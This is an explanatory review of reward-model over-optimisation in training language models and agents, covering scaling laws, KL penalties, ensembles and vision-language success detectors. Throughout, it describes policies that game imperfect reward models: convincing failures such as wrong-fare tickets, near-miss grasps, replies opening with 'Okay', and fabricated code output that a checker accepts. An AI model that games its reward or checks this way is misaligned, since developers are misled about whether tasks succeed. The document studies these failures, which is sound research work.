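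Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, found a much larger effect in mathematics. Their reward model classified about 89% of answers correctly on a separate test. When they froze it and trained a small language model using it as the reward, the language model's average accuracy fell from 54.9% to 38.9%. When they instead updated the reward model during training, accuracy rose to 58.0%, slightly above the 57.5% reached with a rule-based answer checker. The reward model's score on the separate test stayed almost the same as it was updated, so that test did not reveal the frozen model's weakness. The updates needed no human labels, because the rule-based checker identified correct answers and a language model turned them into wrong ones. This method only works where rules can recognise at least some correct answers.

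Repairing a reward model once may not be enough to stop a policy from exploiting it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write counselling replies, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. By the end, about 60% of the replies began with "Okay", and scores on an outside test of counselling were falling. The researchers then retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons aimed at the tricks they had found, but a new policy trained on it learned mostly different tricks. The outside score stayed high for longer when a language model looked for new tricks every five steps and wrote penalties for them.

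Repeated labelling has limits too. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran simulations with small models, collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model over four rounds. Over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

### The cost of labelling long tasks

Labelling for Atari took little time or money. Christiano and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 comparisons took five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 labels an hour, so 6,800 labels would take about nine hours.

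These figures depend on clips that last less than two seconds. In a clip that short, an agent buying a train ticket might only move the cursor to a menu. A person would have to review most of the attempt to notice that it chose the wrong fare. Christiano and colleagues found that, for all but the shortest clips, the time needed to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length. If reviewing one attempt takes three minutes, comparing two takes six, and 5,500 comparisons take 550 hours. At the same minimum wage, that costs about $4,000 instead of $36, and reviewers who can judge legal or medical work earn far more.

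Labels also have to be collected while the policy is still changing. In the human-labelled Atari runs, annotators labelled new clips about every six hours, and the agent trained for another 1.2 million steps in that time. An agent that learns faster, or whose attempts take longer to review, moves further from the labelled examples before anyone can correct the reward. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the number of comparisons would have to fall for real-world use. One way to reduce it is to start with a vision-language model that can already recognise a full shopping cart or a payment page, instead of training a reward model to interpret images from scratch.

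## Measuring over-optimisation against a known true reward

In Atari, researchers could use the hidden game score to tell when an agent had begun to exploit its reward model. Most language tasks have no such score. Researchers can ask people to grade a policy's answers throughout training, but a reliable curve requires many grades. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead of human graders. Their models came from the GPT-3 family and are several generations old, but later researchers still use the set-up and test their own results against the paper's formulas.

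### A large model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT as the "gold" model, treating its scores as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of answers to the same prompt, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

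The experiments used two methods to optimise against the proxy reward. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning updates the weights, here with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the proxy's top answer was "A sponge". With 100 draws, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the top answer was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues averaged over many questions because single questions are noisy. The pothole's score also illustrates that the "true" reward here is itself a model's estimate.

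### Two laws for the rise and fall

Both methods move the policy away from where it started, and KL divergence measures how far. For best-of-n it follows directly from the number of draws, as log n − (n − 1)/n. That gives 1.4 for 10 draws, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues use its square root, d, as their measure of distance. If R is the average gold score, counted from the starting policy's average, their fitted laws are:

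best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The number a mostly sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and b sets how quickly the gain wears off. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b), and returns to zero at d = a/b. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25. At a KL divergence of 25, the policy is no better than it was at the start. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

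Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, not by deriving them. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that they chose it using data up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning law to such methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The law's error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

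KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and also a higher one before the gold score fell. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score.

### What changed the curve

Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, *a* hardly depended on the proxy's size, while *b* shrank steadily as the proxy grew. With a larger proxy, the policy's true reward therefore rose at about the same rate early on, but it kept rising for longer and reached a higher peak.

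More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Going through the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons helped a lot.

The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion parameters and gained less from training, but the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy does not seem to have found the proxy's weaknesses sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

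Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not change the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point, although it raised the proxy score. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, which stopping early would also have done. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the penalty as a safeguard, though the researchers warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

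Their law also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh labels help. Suppose developers split training into k rounds of equal distance and retrain the reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same across rounds, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than with a single round. Four rounds would add about 1.4·b·d. The gain grows slowly with k, which fits the levelling-off in Wolf and colleagues' simulations.

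### Why success rises before it falls

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the reward model isn't enough to explain the fall. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, picking answers with high proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues show that the real share of the gain is the gold score's variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances, so half the apparent gain is real when the two are equal. Under these assumptions, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

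The effect of a KL penalty can be worked out exactly. Suppose an attempt can end in several outcomes. Outcome i starts with probability q_i and has proxy score r_i, and training chooses new probabilities p_i to make this as large as possible:

sum of p_i·r_i − β × sum of p_i·log(p_i/q_i)

The first sum is the average proxy score, the second is the KL divergence, and β is the strength of the penalty.

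Now shift a tiny amount of probability, ε, from outcome j to outcome i. The average score changes by ε(r_i − r_j) and the penalty changes by εβ(log(p_i/q_i) − log(p_j/q_j)). For the best policy, no such shift brings an improvement, so the two changes must be equal. It follows that r_i − β·log(p_i/q_i) has the same value for every outcome. Solving for p_i, and making the probabilities add up to 1, gives:

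p_i = q_i·exp(r_i/β) / (sum of q_j·exp(r_j/β) over all outcomes j)

In other words, multiply each outcome's starting probability by exp(score/β), then divide by the total.

An agent that buys train tickets might start with 20% successes, 15% convincing failures and 65% plain failures. A convincing failure might be a ticket at the wrong tariff with a normal-looking confirmation page. The reward model gives successes 0.8, convincing failures 0.9 and plain failures 0.2. At β = 0.2, the multipliers, exp(reward/β), are exp(4) = 54.6, exp(4.5) = 90.0 and exp(1) = 2.7. Multiplying the starting shares by these gives 10.9, 13.5 and 1.8. Dividing each product by their sum, 26.2, gives new shares of about 42%, 52% and 7%.

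| Penalty β | Successes | Convincing failures | Plain failures | Average proxy score | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 20% | 15% | 65% | 0.43 | 0 |
| 1 | 28% | 23% | 49% | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 52% | 7% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 67% | 0.3% | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 0.05 | 15% | 85% | 0% | 0.88 | 1.43 |

As the penalty weakens, the proxy score keeps rising, but the success rate more than doubles and then drops below its starting value. An outcome's share grows as long as its score is above the current average. At first the plain failures keep the average low, so successes and convincing failures both gain. Once the average passes 0.8, at a β of about 0.215, successes score below average and their share shrinks. With no penalty, only convincing failures would remain. If the reward were correct (1 for a success and 0 for anything else), a β of 0.2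 would give 97% successes.

When a learned reward model scores a convincing failure 0.1 higher than a success, training multiplies the odds of the failure against the success by exp(0.1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. This factor is 1.6 at β = 0.2 and 7.4 at β = 0.05. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the general result that the true reward lost to a faulty proxy depends on an exponential of the proxy's error divided by β.

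The formula describes the best possible policy for a given penalty, which real training doesn't reach. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained models to summarise posts and to give safe answers, PPO and GRPO got clearly less reward than the formula gives for the same KL divergence. Best-of-n came close, but needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the largest KL divergence. A real training run may therefore peak at a different point from the one the formula gives.

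True reward can also fall without rising first. Wahi (2026) works through a case with five possible outputs in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. When the proxy overrates two rare outputs, true reward climbs from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at the equivalent of β = 0.05. When the proxy's largest error is on the most common output, true reward falls from the start. The ticket agent's true reward would also fall from the start if the reward model gave successes less than about 0.33, because successes would then score below the initial average.

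### Harmless errors, and errors that defeat the penalty

An error that is the same for every outcome does not affect training. If the reward model adds 0.1 to every score, the formula multiplies every product by exp(0.1/β), the total grows by the same factor, and the shares stay the same. Wahi makes the same point about best-of-n sampling, where a constant error leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. Such an error will still mislead a person who reads the scores as success rates. A judge that answers only yes or no can't raise every score by the same amount. If it is lenient, it accepts some failures and not others, and training then favours the ones it accepts.

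At the other extreme, a KL penalty can't contain the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

Suppose the chance that an answer's reward exceeds t is 1/t³. Answers with rewards over 1,000 then have a starting probability of one in a billion. If a policy raises their total probability to 1%, they contribute at least 10 to its average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. Answers with rewards over a million can contribute the same amount with a total probability of just one in 100,000, which reduces the KL divergence to about 0.0003. With still higher rewards, the policy can keep its average reward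 high while the KL penalty approaches zero. Such a policy gives the same answers as before training on nearly every prompt, so people gain nothing from its high average reward.

This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance that the reward exceeds t is exp(−t), putting 1% of the probability on rewards over 1,000 requires a KL divergence of about 10, and aiming for even higher rewards doesn't reduce the divergence.

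Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using random text, text from a Llama model, and a search for text with unusually high rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. The highest-scoring text from the search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring but not proof, because they couldn't search all possible text. A reward with fixed limits, such as a judge's score from 0 to 1, can't have heavy tails. But limits also have a drawback where the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a capped reward would give an agent that trades shares no reason to care about very large losses.

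Ordinary over-optimisation can occur even when scores have fixed limits, as in the ticket example, where every score lies between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality indefinitely. They think Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall because real errors do depend on quality. The errors in the ticket example also depend on quality, because the reward model overrates one type of failure.

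Over-optimisation can happen even when the proxy's errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly but adds noise to the scores of middling ones. If the noise is large enough, most of the highest-scoring answers are middling ones with scores inflated by noise, and selecting harder for the score brings average quality back to its level before selection.

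### Why a good test result is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on attempts held out from its training. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask what a good result on this test guarantees about a policy trained with that model. They measure the policy by its *regret*, the gap between its true reward and the best achievable.

A low enough error in the reward model guarantees low regret, provided that the data covers every action in every situation. According to Lukas Fluri's online summary, also called *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, the permitted error is proportional to the probability of the rarest case in the data. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 recorded attempts show an agent buying a ticket for the wrong year, and that the reward model gives these a 1 instead of a 0. If it is right about everything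 else, its average error is 0.001, but a policy trained on it might still learn to buy only tickets for the wrong year.

The summary's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of those styles will hardly appear in the training data. More data of the same kind may not help, because if there are 1,000 non-overlapping ways to fail, at least one makes up 0.1% or less of any dataset.

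Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with a KL penalty. The reward model can overrate a rare action by enough to outweigh the penalty and still do well on the test, because the action rarely appears there. The exponential formula suggests that limiting the score's range protects against this only if β is large enough. If scores lie between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds of one outcome against another by at most exp(1/β). At β = 0.2 that is 148, so a failure that starts at one in a million stays rare. At β = 0.05 it is about 485 million, so the same failure could become common.

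These worst-case results prove that a misleading reward model can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri acknowledges in the summary that deep learning usually does better than the worst case. Still, training does sometimes produce such a model, as it did with the frozen reward model in Hong and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

### How much optimisation the data supports

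Gao and colleagues found no clean scaling law for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, and a rule for how far a policy should move.

In their model, the true reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws lies roughly σ√(2·log N) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and say nothing about the rest, so even a perfect use of the data can only find the best of those 2M. The KL divergence sets a second ceiling, because a policy that may move only a distance K can't concentrate fully on the best answer. Together these give:

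gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is smaller than the logarithm, the gain can grow with √K, much as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K passes the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise the true reward and risks over-optimisation.

Developers should therefore let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With ten times as much data, they can allow an increase in KL of about 2.3, however much data they started with. The maximum reward grows even more slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the logarithm, but raises the maximum reward by only about 40%.

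Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Results were similar when they reweighted the answers with the exponential formula, and the fit was only slightly worse when about a third of the labels were wrong.

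The experiment supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth more strongly than the exact formula. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on plain log M was practically as good, explaining 99.0% of the variation, although the square root fit better for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to find each peak, which developers can't do in practice. They selected among ready-made answers without training a policy. The theory is pessimistic in one respect, because real reward models learn something about answers they have never seen.

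### Ensembles of reward models

If one reward model overrates convincing failures, a second one might not. An *ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five. They trained all five models on the same data, varying only random details such as the order of the examples. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

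The study compared three ways of combining the reward models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four models give 0.9 to a failed attempt that looks convincing and the fifth gives it 0.3, while all five give a successful attempt 0.8. The failed attempt's average is 0.78, barely below the successful one's, but its lowest score is 0.3, which removes any incentive to prefer it.

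With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation at up to 12,500 draws. Plain averaging over-optimised when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Preventing it with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times as strong, and the policy then learned noticeably less.

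Ensembles take more compute to run, though their members can share most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three separate output layers, and it performed about as well as three full models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about the answers that optimisation favoured, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time.

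An ensemble benefits from disagreement among its reward models. In a test on summaries of online posts, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and one whose members came from five different pretraining runs reached 90%.

Every member of the ensemble shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, roughly 50% of its answers were in list form, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. This happened both with the ensemble and with most of its members individually. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

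Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain mathematically why enlarging an ensemble removes only some of its errors. As an ensemble grows, its average score approaches the average that all such models would give. Independent errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, so five models cut them by a factor of about 2.2, but an error that every model makes stays the same size. The same applies to panels of language-model judges, which, as Wahi notes, can share a bias towards long answers or familiar phrases.

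Shared errors can also hide over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model for evaluation, but it was trained on the same preference data as the models it was checking. When they also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen that data, to compare the answers, they found more cases in which further training had made the policy worse.

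## Vision-language models that judge whether a task was done

Unlike the Atari reward models, a vision-language model already recognises many objects and actions before anyone trains it as a judge, and in principle one model can judge any task a person can describe. In 2023, two groups of researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, used such models to produce rewards. One group fine-tuned a model to answer a question about a video, and the other used a model to measure how closely an image matched a description. Those models are now several generations old, but the ideas and some of the weaknesses remain.

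### Asking whether the agent succeeded

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to judge whether a task was done. They called the method SuccessVQA, where VQA stands for visual question answering. People marked the moment in each recorded attempt when the task was complete. The researchers cut the recordings into seven-second clips, kept eight frames of each, and added a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The correct answer was yes if the task was complete at the end of the clip. Fine-tuning changed the layers that process images but not the language layers.

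The detector judged one clip at a time, so the researchers needed a rule for whole attempts. A robot's attempt counted as a success if the detector answered no for the first clip and yes for the last. In a simulated household, where the task might be an action rather than a final state, a yes on any clip was enough. The second rule lets false positives add up. If a detector wrongly accepts 5% of clips at random, a failed attempt of ten clips passes about 40% of the time.

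Du and colleagues compared Flamingo with reward models that other researchers had built specifically for the household and for a robot arm that inserted and removed gears. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of successes a detector accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

| Test | Purpose-built model | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household: new attempts | 80.6% | 83.4% |
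| Household: new agents, familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| Household: new agents, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |
| Robot inserting a large gear: familiar camera | 99.1% | 95.0% |
| Same task: different camera | 50.9% | 89.7% |
| Same task: extra objects in view | 71.8% | 90.6% |

The purpose-built robot models were better than Flamingo under familiar conditions. When the camera was moved, some of them did no better than chance, and Flamingo was more accurate on five of the six gear tasks. Flamingo had more trouble with new instructions than with new camera views. Even after training on about 547,000 household trajectories, it scored 59.3% on new household tasks, far below the roughly 88% that human raters reach.

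The third domain was video from cameras that people wore while cooking, cleaning or gardening. Clips that ended before an object changed state served as failures, though they often showed the start of the right action. After fine-tuning, Flamingo reached 99% accuracy on its training clips but only 62% on new videos. Without fine-tuning it scored 50%, and four worked examples in the prompt raised that to 52%.

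The researchers also used the detectors to select human demonstrations for a robot to imitate. The robot inserted the large gear in 30% of attempts when Flamingo selected the demonstrations and 33% when the purpose-built model did. This is an easy test for a detector, because the robot never trained against it and so had no chance to exploit it. Du and colleagues called for more work on false positives before anyone used such a detector as a reward.

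### Comparing an image with a description

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image and a text each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The two embeddings point in similar directions if the text fits the image, and the cosine of the angle between them measures this similarity.

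A similarity of 0.30 means little by itself, so the researchers also compared the image with negative texts, which described other tasks in the same environment. A softmax turned the similarities into a probability for the goal:

p(goal) = exp(s_goal/τ) / (sum of exp(s_k/τ) over all texts k, including the goal)

Here s is a similarity and τ, the temperature, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probability. The reward is 1 if the probability exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent's task is to open a phone's calculator, and the screen has a similarity of 0.30 to the text for the calculator and 0.25 and 0.22 to the texts for two other apps. With τ = 0.02, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.08 + 0.02), or 91%, so the reward is 1 if the threshold is 80%.

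The formula depends only on the differences between the similarities, so a screen that fits all three texts badly, with similarities of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07, also gets 91%. The negative texts therefore have to cover the things an agent might do instead of the task. Baumli and colleagues took theirs from a list of tasks possible in the environment.

In one study, researchers trained agents from scratch in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone, using only rewards from CLIP. The true reward rose with CLIP's reward, although a gap remained between them, and the researchers saw no over-optimisation within their training budget. Enlarging the CLIP model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made its rewards more accurate and the agents more successful. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found a sharper effect of model size with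 a simulated humanoid, which learned its tasks only with the largest public CLIP model. In the Android experiments, the prompt "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because captions on the web describe what a picture shows.

On longer tasks, similarity rewards can give credit to failed attempts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share nearly all their words but lead to different results. Their similarity models also gave high scores to attempts that did the steps in the wrong order or stopped halfway. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward by moving in roughly the right direction instead of making the harder, well-timed moves. Agents trained on such rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar situations. When Huang and colleagues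 simulated false positives and false negatives separately, the false positives hurt learning more.

### How accurate detectors are in 2026

General-purpose models can now judge an attempt without fine-tuning, and Google DeepMind uses its Gemini model this way to reward SIMA 2. The broadest accuracy test is *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), which tested 13 detectors on whether they could tell if each of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources had succeeded. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, whereas many earlier tests relied on staged or edited ones.

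The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 77%. Gemma-4-31B, a model with downloadable weights, reached 75%, and GPT-4o 69%. Results varied more between sources than between these models. Gemma scored 95% on one set of staged failures but 58% on assembly work, where no detector exceeded 60% in the main comparison. When a camera shows the whole workbench, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully in its hole.

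Five of the detectors were models that developers had fine-tuned to detect robot failures or grade robot attempts. All five scored below the general models they came from, two of them only marginally:

| Fine-tuned detector | Balanced accuracy | Same model before fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardian | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| RoboReward-8B | 61.9% | 67.5% |
| ViFailback-8B | 58.7% | 67.5% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 51.4% | 55.5% |
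| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 50.3% | 50.6% |

RoboFAC's developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in their test were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have done about as well. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, the model labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

Fine-tuning does help on a familiar robot, meaning one that appeared in the training data. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), it raised a model's balanced accuracy on such a robot from 88.1% to 95.2%, but accuracy on unfamiliar robots and laboratories slipped from 79.4% to 78.2%. The newer GPT-6 Astra, which FailBench did not test, scored 93.3% on the familiar robot from only four frames per attempt. FailBench's 77% averages over many difficult settings, so a developer with clear camera views and simple tasks can expect better.

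Navasardyan and colleagues also read Gemma's written reasoning for some of its mistakes. When the evidence was ambiguous, the model tended to assume success. In one case, it wrote about whether a toy was in a drawer or only at the opening, did not settle the question, and accepted the attempt. In another, it described grapes as inside the gripper because they appeared to be there from one camera, although two other views showed them on the table. The inspection was informal and covered few cases, but more reasoning does not seem to fix such mistakes, because Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones.

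Giving the detector a closer view helped a little. In one experiment, Gemini saw four frames and the instruction, and drew a box around the area that would show whether the task was done. It then judged the attempt from the recording cropped to that box. Balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best detectors improved accuracy by about as much but cost three times as much to run.

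*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 robot reward models, including newer general models, on 1,117 videos. The best were good at ranking whole attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt at a task in at least three quarters of cases, while a random pick would be right less than half the time. But general models were much better at detecting that a robot had dropped an object than that it had put one in the wrong place, an error that looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. None of the 27 could report that the camera had missed the decisive evidence.

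### What a 77% accurate detector rewards

Balanced accuracy gives successes and failures equal weight, but an agent early in training mostly fails. If the agent succeeds in 5% of 1,000 attempts and the detector is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures, the detector will accept an average of 38.5 of the 50 successes and 23% of the 950 failures, or 218.5. Only about 15% of the 257 rewarded attempts will be real successes.

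The share of rewarded attempts that are real successes rises as the agent improves, to 46% when it succeeds in one attempt in five and 77% when it succeeds in half. The share also depends on which errors the detector makes, even at the same balanced accuracy of 77%. At the start of training, it is 34% for a strict detector that accepts 60% of successes and 6% of failures, and 11% for a lenient one that accepts 94% of successes and 40% of failures.

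### Random errors mainly slow learning

An agent can still learn from a reward that is wrong 85% of the time it is given, if the errors are random. The detector accepts a success 77% of the time and a failure 23% of the time, so a success is more than three times as likely to earn a reward. If the agent learned to reproduce exactly the mix of attempts the detector accepted, its success rate would rise from 5% to 15%. Repeating this would raise it to 37%, then 66%, then 87%.

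*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same effect for GRPO. With correct rewards, successes receive an average reward of 1 and failures 0. With this detector, the averages are 0.77 and 0.23, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.54. The gap is the share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The best detector on assembly work reached a balanced accuracy of 60%, which gives a gap of only 0.20. In the paper's analysis, the policy improves as long as the gap is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. Experiments with a small coding model showed the same boundary.

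GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which adds to the delay when successes are rare. At a 5% success rate, the standard deviation is 0.22 with correct rewards and 0.44 with the detector's. The advantages of a success and a failure therefore differ by about 4.6 with correct rewards and 1.2 with the detector's, so learning starts at roughly a quarter of the normal speed. It reaches about half the normal speed by the time the agent succeeds in half its attempts.

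A delay can become a permanent loss if training stops early or includes a KL penalty. The best policy under such a penalty follows an exponential formula. With β = 0.2, the formula gives an agent that starts at a 5% success rate a final rate of 89% if rewards are correct, but only 44% if random errors shrink the gap in average reward between success and failure from 1 to 0.54. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, reports that one Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model in the same study collapsed with 30% flipped.

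### Systematic errors redirect it

An error is *systematic* if it depends on something in the attempt, such as an object hidden behind the gripper. The policy can then learn to produce whatever triggers the error. Suppose the same agent starts with 5% successes, 5% near misses (such as a gripper closed just beside the object) and 90% plain failures. The detector accepts 77% of successes, every near miss and 19% of plain failures. It rejects 77% of all failures, so an accuracy test on the agent's first attempts would give the same result as for the detector with random errors.

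The table shows what happens if the agent again learns to reproduce the accepted attempts in every round:

| Round | Random errors: successes | Random errors: accepted | Systematic errors: successes | Systematic errors: near misses | Systematic errors: accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 5% | 26% | 5% | 5% | 26% |
| 1 | 15% | 31% | 15% | 19% | 43% |
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 27% | 45% | 71% |
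| 3 | 66% | 59% | 29% | 64% | 87% |
| 4 | 87% | 70% | 26% | 73% | 93% |
| 10 | over 99% | 77% | 7% | 93% | 98% |

The success rates are the same in round 1. By round 10, nearly all attempts succeed under random errors, while 93% are near misses under systematic errors. The detector accepts 98% of attempts under systematic errors and 77% under random errors, so a developer who saw only the acceptance rate would think the failing agent was doing better.

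In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how a checker's errors affect training, using arithmetic problems whose answers a program can verify. They planted specific errors in the checker and trained small language models on its verdicts. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write Python-like code, which was never run, and to make up its output. "Certainly" did less damage because a model can start with that word and still solve the problem correctly.

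These outcomes depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger earned. The initial error rate did not predict them, and training could collapse even when that rate was very low. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Systematic false negatives were also less harmful. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as usual.

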